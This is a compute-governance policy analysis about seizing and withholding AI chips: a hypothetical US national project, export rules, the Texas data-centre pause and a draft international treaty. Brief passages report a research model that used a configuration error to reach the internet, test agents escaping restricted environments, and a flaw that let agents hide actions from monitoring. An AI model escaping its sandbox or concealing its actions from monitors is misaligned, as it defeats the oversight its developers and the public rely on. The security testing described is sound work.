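Suppose the president orders a national AI project on 1 January 2027. The following estimate shows roughly what the project could have running after a week, three months, one year and three years. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Law:** Congress has renewed the Act, and companies obey while their lawyers go to court.
- **Starting stock:** All 33 million H100e sold worldwide by mid-2026 are running, and 72% of them, or 24 million, are in the United States. The American stock then doubles every year, which is slower than the world's stock grew in the year to June 2026.
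- **Public machines:** The Department of Energy frees half of its three big supercomputers in a week and the rest within three months. Solstice starts work during the first year.
- **Cloud capacity:** Companies hand over 2% of the starting stock in a week, 10% in three months and 20% in a year.
- **Chip deliveries:** The project gets a quarter of the chips that enter service in the United States in 2027, in the buildings already planned for them. It takes no more after that, in line with the one-year limit in the proposed amendment.
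- **New sites:** One site grows as fast as Colossus 2 did in its first year. By January 2030 the government has 10 gigawatts of new sites, with twice as much computing per watt as the GB200.

| Million H100e in operation | One week | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public machines | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Redirected cloud capacity | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Diverted chip deliveries | 0 | 1.1 | 6 | 6 |
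| New sites | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 24 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **3.6** | **11.5** | **35** |
| Share of AI compute running in the country | 2% | 13% | 24% | 18% |

The cloud percentages are the least certain numbers here. Cloud companies can stop their cheaper spot jobs immediately. These jobs took up about a quarter of Alibaba's GPUs, but American companies don't publish a comparable figure, so the example assumes only 2%. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 assumes that a company could gather 10–40% of existing supply, and the later percentages come from the lower half of that range. At 40%, the one-year total would be 16 million H100e.

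In the first year, the project's compute depends almost entirely on the government's legal powers. If courts stopped the government from redirecting capacity and diverting deliveries, the project would have less than 0.8 million H100e after a year, about half of Colossus 2, plus whatever it could rent or buy on the open market. It might have a good opportunity to do so in the spring, because SpaceX or Anthropic could give notice on chips rented for up to $3.1 billion a month.

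These chips would be scattered over hundreds of sites, so a single training run could not easily use them all. The scattering would hamper inference and research experiments much less. If one training run could use all 11.5 million H100e for 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, or 70 times the computation used to train Grok 4.

Money would be a smaller problem than law in the first year. Compensation for the redirected cloud capacity would cost $56 billion a year at the late-2025 price or $130 billion at Anthropic's price for Colossus. The diverted chips would cost another $80–100 billion at GB200 prices. At the lower rental price, the total would be $136–156 billion, about 60% of what Apollo's peak share of GDP would be today. At the higher price, it would be $210–230 billion, close to the full Apollo share. The chips for the new sites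 would cost about $200 billion in total if they keep getting cheaper at the usual rate.

New sites would probably take the longest because of their power supply. The administration has already begun using the Defense Production Act for energy. In March 2026 Trump gave the Department of Energy direct authority over allocation under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. A priority order can move a data centre ahead of other customers waiting for a transformer or gas turbine, but it can't increase the factory's output that month. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported similar doubts among experts in October, when the administration said it would use the Act's funds to increase oil refining.

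### Would a state project be worth the disruption?

An emergency project would damage the businesses whose chips it took. In the example, the cloud companies give up a fifth of their initial capacity when they already have more customers than they can serve. Hospitals, banks and software firms that have built AI into their work would pay higher prices or lose access. Investors might also put less money into data centres if they expected the government to take the chips, although a guaranteed government buyer might reassure lenders. The damage would be greatest in the first months, before new deliveries could replace what the project took. Because the country's stock of computing power would double over the same year, most of the harm would come from slower growth rather than an absolute cut.

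The staff are harder to replace. The Act governs contracts between the government and companies and doesn't oblige engineers to stay in their jobs. Some researchers might leave if they expected the military to use their work for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. Others might be keen to join, and Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Losing the best engineers would set the project back as much as losing chips, since a less experienced team may need nearly twice as many chips for the same training run.

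The growth of private compute is probably the strongest objection to a separate state project. In the example, the project's share of the country's AI compute peaks at 24% after a year and then falls, even though the government goes on to build 10 gigawatts of sites. If OpenAI's internal forecast is right, it alone will have 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027. At the GB200's efficiency, that would be 14.5 million H100e, more than the project would have gathered from the whole country.

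A government in a hurry would therefore do better to work through a leading developer that already has chips, software and staff. It could pay that developer to do the work and use priority orders to get it more chips. This could begin within days if the developer agreed, since OpenAI and Anthropic each probably have several million H100e at the end of 2026. If the developer refused, the government would face the same unanswered legal questions as in its dispute with Anthropic in February.

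## How much compute could be withheld from AGI projects, and how fast?

The legal powers that could gather chips for a state project could also keep chips away from other projects, which MIRI asked about in its second question in 2014. The United States could in principle reach most of the world's AI compute within days, since American companies own at least 74% of it. That may not be enough, because a cluster of 100,000 H100e, or 0.3% of all AI compute sold by mid-2026, could do a training run five times the size of GPT-4's in a month.

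Compute is still easier to control than the other things AI developers need. Researchers carry ideas in their heads, and finished models are easy to copy. But AI chips depend on TSMC, three memory makers and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A few companies own most of the chips, and the largest data centers are hard to hide.

The shares for cloud customers and developers in the table refer to AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

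| Point of control | Compute it reaches | How soon it acts | Who can use it | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | All new chips, no existing ones | Up to four months | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States | No general halt so far |
| Chip exports | About a fifth of new supply | Days | Mainly the United States | American rules since 2022 |
| Data-centre approval | New sites in one state or country | One to several years | State and national governments | Texas, since August 2026 |
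| Cloud customers | About 18% (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Minutes technically, months under most rules and contracts | Cloud companies and governments | An American rule since November 2026 |
| Orders to developers | About 38% (the five largest) | Hours to days | Developers and their governments | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |

### Chip production and exports

A halt to chip production would leave every working chip in place. Chips already in production could keep deliveries going for nearly four months unless governments also held back finished chips. After that, the effect on total computing power would grow quickly, because 62% of the stock in mid-2026 was less than a year old. A one-year halt in deliveries starting in mid-2026 would have kept the total at 33 million H100e, instead of about 80 million if it had kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

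No government has tried a general halt, but the United States has restricted exports since October 2022, when the Commerce Department limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the department had to revise its rules a year later. The first version relied partly on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia designed fast chips with slower links for Chinese customers. The new version used performance density, computing speed relative to the area of silicon. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to make it harder for resellers to pass chips on to China.

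Despite export controls, smugglers brought in perhaps a third of the compute that China had at the end of 2025. CNAS estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The controls have clearly made it harder for Chinese companies to get compute, but enough has still got through for at least one very large cluster.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. American officials had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Commerce Department changed this in November 2026 with a rule that the National Law Review describes in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more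 than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it uses for each number. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and more than 50 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The limit is low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site, if data centres know who their customers are. Linked data centres count together, but unconnected sites seem to count separately, so a Chinese company might still rent small clusters in several places. These would be more useful for inference and experiments than for a large training run.

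The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting that much compute to a Chinese company, its operator must get American permission. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that companies have 90 days to make existing arrangements comply. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the Commerce Department will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

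Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies, and lets factories hand over only certain designers' chips without a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

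Nobody knows yet how much compute the new rule will withhold. If the earlier estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are both right, Chinese companies were renting roughly 0.8 million H100e abroad, or about 4% of the world total at the end of 2025. The rule may withhold less than that, because officials can grant licences case by case, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. Its legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority.

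### Cutting off cloud customers

Cloud companies could also withhold compute from American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and a cloud company can technically close a customer's account within minutes. Contracts normally make this much slower. Even SpaceX's unusually short contract with Anthropic requires 90 days' notice.

A restriction on renting would also not affect developers that own their chips. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and SpaceXAI together used about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. To treat all five alike, a government would need to give orders to the owners of data centres as well as to companies that rent them out.

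### Checking where chips are

Export rules would be easier to enforce if officials could check where chips are. In a common proposal, a server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur couldn't be in Shanghai. The check wouldn't show who was renting the chip or what it was computing.

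*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, discusses location checks on chips. It notes that current chips lack the necessary firmware, owners could refuse to update it, and the chips' security would probably not withstand a determined state. It cites an estimate that robust on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Location checks would therefore help more against resellers than against governments.

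If new chips were required to have location checks, more than 60% of the world's AI compute would have them a year after makers began including them, assuming the stock kept growing as it did in the year to mid-2026. The older chips could still be used for a large training run, which needs only a small share of the world's stock.

### Approvals and electricity in Texas

Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Texas governor ordered ERCOT, which runs the state's main electricity grid, to stop connecting new data centres until the state had audited them. He wanted to know about their finances, owners, power and water use, and effects on nearby communities, and AI safety wasn't among his reasons.

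ERCOT had received requests to connect 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record demand was 91 gigawatts, and more than 1,800 projects were waiting (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). If the data centres used chips as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, their share would power more than 500 million H100e, over 15 times all the AI compute sold by mid-2026. Companies clearly won't build most of these projects, so the queue greatly overstates how much compute the pause withheld.

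The order stopped approvals immediately but didn't affect data centres that were already running. Because large sites usually take more than a year to build, most of the compute lost, if any, would have come online in 2027 or later. Developers could also avoid the order. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the order might not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid. xAI had already shown in Memphis that a large site can start running on gas turbines.

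Abbott had to issue a further order on 21 September to stop environmental permits. In October campaigners found that some construction permits were still going through, and the environmental regulator responded by shutting down its automated filing system. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator resumed normal reviews in November, after ERCOT finished gathering information about community impacts. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

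That decision didn't by itself restart grid connections. The audit had grown from up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*) to 465 by November, and ERCOT planned to report its findings on 10 December. The pause could also return in a stricter form, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium and takes office in January.

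Cutting off electricity to working data centres would act much faster than refusing permits. It would also stop everything else those data centres do, including any work for hospitals and banks. No government is known to have done this to a large AI site to restrain AI development.

### How fast can a developer stop and restart?

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days by the company's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

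OpenAI spent the 11 days tightening its security. It had AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found software flaws that let them reach the internet. The 11 days therefore show how long OpenAI needed to find and fix such problems. Restarting the chips probably took little of that time, because developers regularly save the state of a training run and can continue it after an interruption.

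OpenAI hasn't published how much compute the pause affected. As an illustration, suppose that half of its fleet at the end of 2025, about 0.87 million H100e, would otherwise have been training at 40% utilisation:

870,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 950,000 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the computation used to train Grok 4. OpenAI had more chips by September 2026, but it may have used some of them for other work during the pause.

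A company can stop its own training with an internal instruction. A government would need legal authority and a way to check that the company complied. The Defense Production Act was written to get goods and services for national defence, so a president would probably struggle to use it to forbid a training run. Checking compliance would also be difficult. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test the safety of AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

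Developers in other countries would keep working during a national pause. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected a joint American and Chinese pause to last longer, but thought developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years if the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere. Countries other than the United States and China had received about 6 million H100e by mid-2026, enough for 60 clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

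### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to fill these gaps. It would forbid the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers could build it safely. They admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. Its main provisions on compute are:

- **Large training runs:** Countries ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. They also ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the treaty.
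- **Medium runs:** A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check its code and methods.
- **Registration:** Within 120 days, countries register every cluster with more than 16 H100e of speed or memory and bring it into a declared site. They update the register every 90 days.
- **Use:** Inspectors monitor what the chips are doing. If they can't tell, the chips stay off.
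- **Production:** Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Factories that they can't monitor stop making AI chips, and the treaty's council may cap the world's yearly output.

Training GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The limit is low because nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep making each FLOP more useful.

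Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023). The third column of the table shows the size of cluster that would reach each limit in 90 days, using 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation.

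| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Cluster that reaches the limit in 90 days | Separate limit on a system's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 320 H100e | 16 H100e outside declared sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 H100e | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 H100e | 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 H100e | 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100s |

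A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but requires inspectors to find much smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for sites above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear sites, so inspecting the large data centres would be a task of similar size, but inspecting all the small ones too would be many times bigger.

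The draft is inconsistent about how long this would take. The main text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e. A schedule in an appendix has them register clusters of 10,000 H100e on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but leaves the smallest until the second year. The later date seems more realistic, given how many sites officials would need to check. But the early stages would still cover much of the world's compute, because compute is concentrated in large sites.

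### How much could stay undeclared?

The usual formula shows how little compute a secret project would need. For 100,000 H100e at 40% utilisation:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The next table applies the same assumptions to other sizes. The last column combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues with those of Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size of cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance that others would find it |
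|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 29 days | High, though an effort to hide it might succeed |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 289 days | Fairly high, but much lower if a state hides it |
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 8 years | Uncertain |
| 100 H100e | 289 days | 79 years | Low |
| 16 H100e | 5 years | About 500 years | Very low |

Nobody has published reliable percentages for these chances. The dividing line of 10,000 H100e comes from one public test, in which a computer program identified every known data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, and that their own estimates for deliberately hidden sites are very uncertain.

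Koopmanschap and Barten used ownership data to estimate the largest possible hidden stock of AI chips. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.4 million to other owners. Researchers could probably trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100 equivalents.

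A million H100e in one place could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. This is an extreme upper bound, because the site would need more than 800 megawatts even with GB200s and would be among the largest in the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is still enough to make a site conspicuous.

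If inspectors tracked every new chip, countries would need to search for hidden stocks only when the treaty began. Hidden chips would become a smaller share of the world's compute as the declared stock grew. But Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which growth in the declared stock wouldn't reduce.

### The problem of better algorithms

Improvements in algorithms weaken every fixed limit on compute. According to research cited in the draft treaty, the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. The cluster needed to train it in 29 days would shrink accordingly:

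| Years from now | Computation needed | Cluster needed for 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 H100e |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 33,000 H100e |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 11,000 H100e |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,700 H100e |

After about two years, the cluster would be near the size at which detection becomes unreliable. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

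*Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Training over the internet makes this harder. Covenant-72B, which was trained that way, used about half as much computation as the draft treaty's threshold for a ban, but 50 times its threshold for requiring approval. Its participants would have had to register, since the eight B200 chips each used are worth about 18 H100e. A future network of home computers would be much harder to register, although the treaty's definition would cover machines working together on one job.

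Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips. Their draft bans work that would make general AI models more capable, and it limits medium-sized training runs to approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. These restrictions would still be much harder to verify than a register of chips, because a few people can develop an algorithm without a large building or unusual electricity use.

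The threefold rate comes from years when researchers could publish freely and had more compute for experiments each year. A treaty would take away much of both, so progress would probably slow. Nobody has good evidence on how much it would slow, and how long a compute limit could work depends heavily on that.

### Inference and small experiments

A limit on training runs doesn't cover everything developers do with compute. Most research compute goes to experiments, and the draft treaty lets anyone do runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Its drafters calculate that 16 H100s could complete a run of that size every week. A laboratory could learn a lot from many small runs, although some results would need testing at a larger scale.

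Inference may matter more as models improve. Recent models often give better answers when they use more computation on each question, and AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. If someone has already trained a model that can cause serious harm or speed up research, a ban on new training comes too late. Scher and colleagues accept this and say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, which is their main argument for acting before such a model exists.

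Restricting inference would also affect far more people than restricting training. A government could stop one company's training run without customers noticing for months, but they would notice a limit on inference the same day.

### Who would control the controllers?

Whoever controls compute could also control who may develop AI. Under the draft treaty, a run of 10^22 FLOP would need the consent of both the American and the Chinese inspectors. At the August 2026 market price of about $3 an hour for an H100, such a run costs roughly $8,000 to $21,000, depending on how efficiently the chips work. Either government could therefore block a project that a small university department could afford. Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips from its members.

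Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. To limit this risk, they propose narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because the first superintelligence might otherwise give one to ten people unrivalled power.

That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away, the restrictions would concentrate power now to prevent a distant danger. But five companies already own most compute, and American export rules already let the US government decide whether a Chinese company may rent 760 H100s in a third country. A treaty would add checks on the companies and on each government, but it would also give the two governments together more power over everyone else.

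### What a pause would leave in place

The draft treaty would let data centres keep running existing models. This avoids most of the damage to users, but it leaves the chips ready for training. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's fleet, or 0.87 million H100e, served inference. If OpenAI had moved those chips to training, they could have reached 10^26 FLOP in just over three days. Anthropic switches chips between inference and training every night, so such a move can be made within hours, at least by a company that has prepared for it.

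The draft lets inspectors limit the speed of the links between chips, which could slow the change because training needs faster links than most inference does. A country that left the treaty would have to restore the network before it could start a large training run. Turning the chips off would make violations easier to see but would also stop inference. Only dismantling the chips and their supply chain would create a long delay, which Scher and colleagues put at a decade or more. They chose not to propose this because of its cost.

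The stock would also keep growing during a pause if chip makers carried on as usual. The table starts from 33 million H100e in mid-2026 and shows how long a tenth of the stock would take to complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's.

| Situation | World stock | Time to 10^28 FLOP on a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33 million H100e | 88 days |
| After two years, with flat sales | 95 million | 30 days |
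| After two years, if the stock doubles yearly | 132 million | 22 days |
| After two years, if makers only replace old chips | 33 million | 88 days |

Better algorithms would add to this effect. If over two years the stock quadrupled and algorithms improved ninefold, the same share of the world's chips could do 36 times as much useful training. Developers might then make several years of progress within months of a pause ending. OpenAI's 11 days were too short for this to matter, since the world's stock grows by about 3% in that time.

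The treaty's cap on yearly chip production would prevent most of the accumulation. Makers could replace worn-out chips and add a modest number for approved uses. This would be expensive for users, who already want more compute than chip makers can supply, and for investors who have paid for new factories and data centres. Governments could instead let production continue and keep the extra chips switched off, but each new chip would then shorten the time a country needed to catch up after leaving the treaty.
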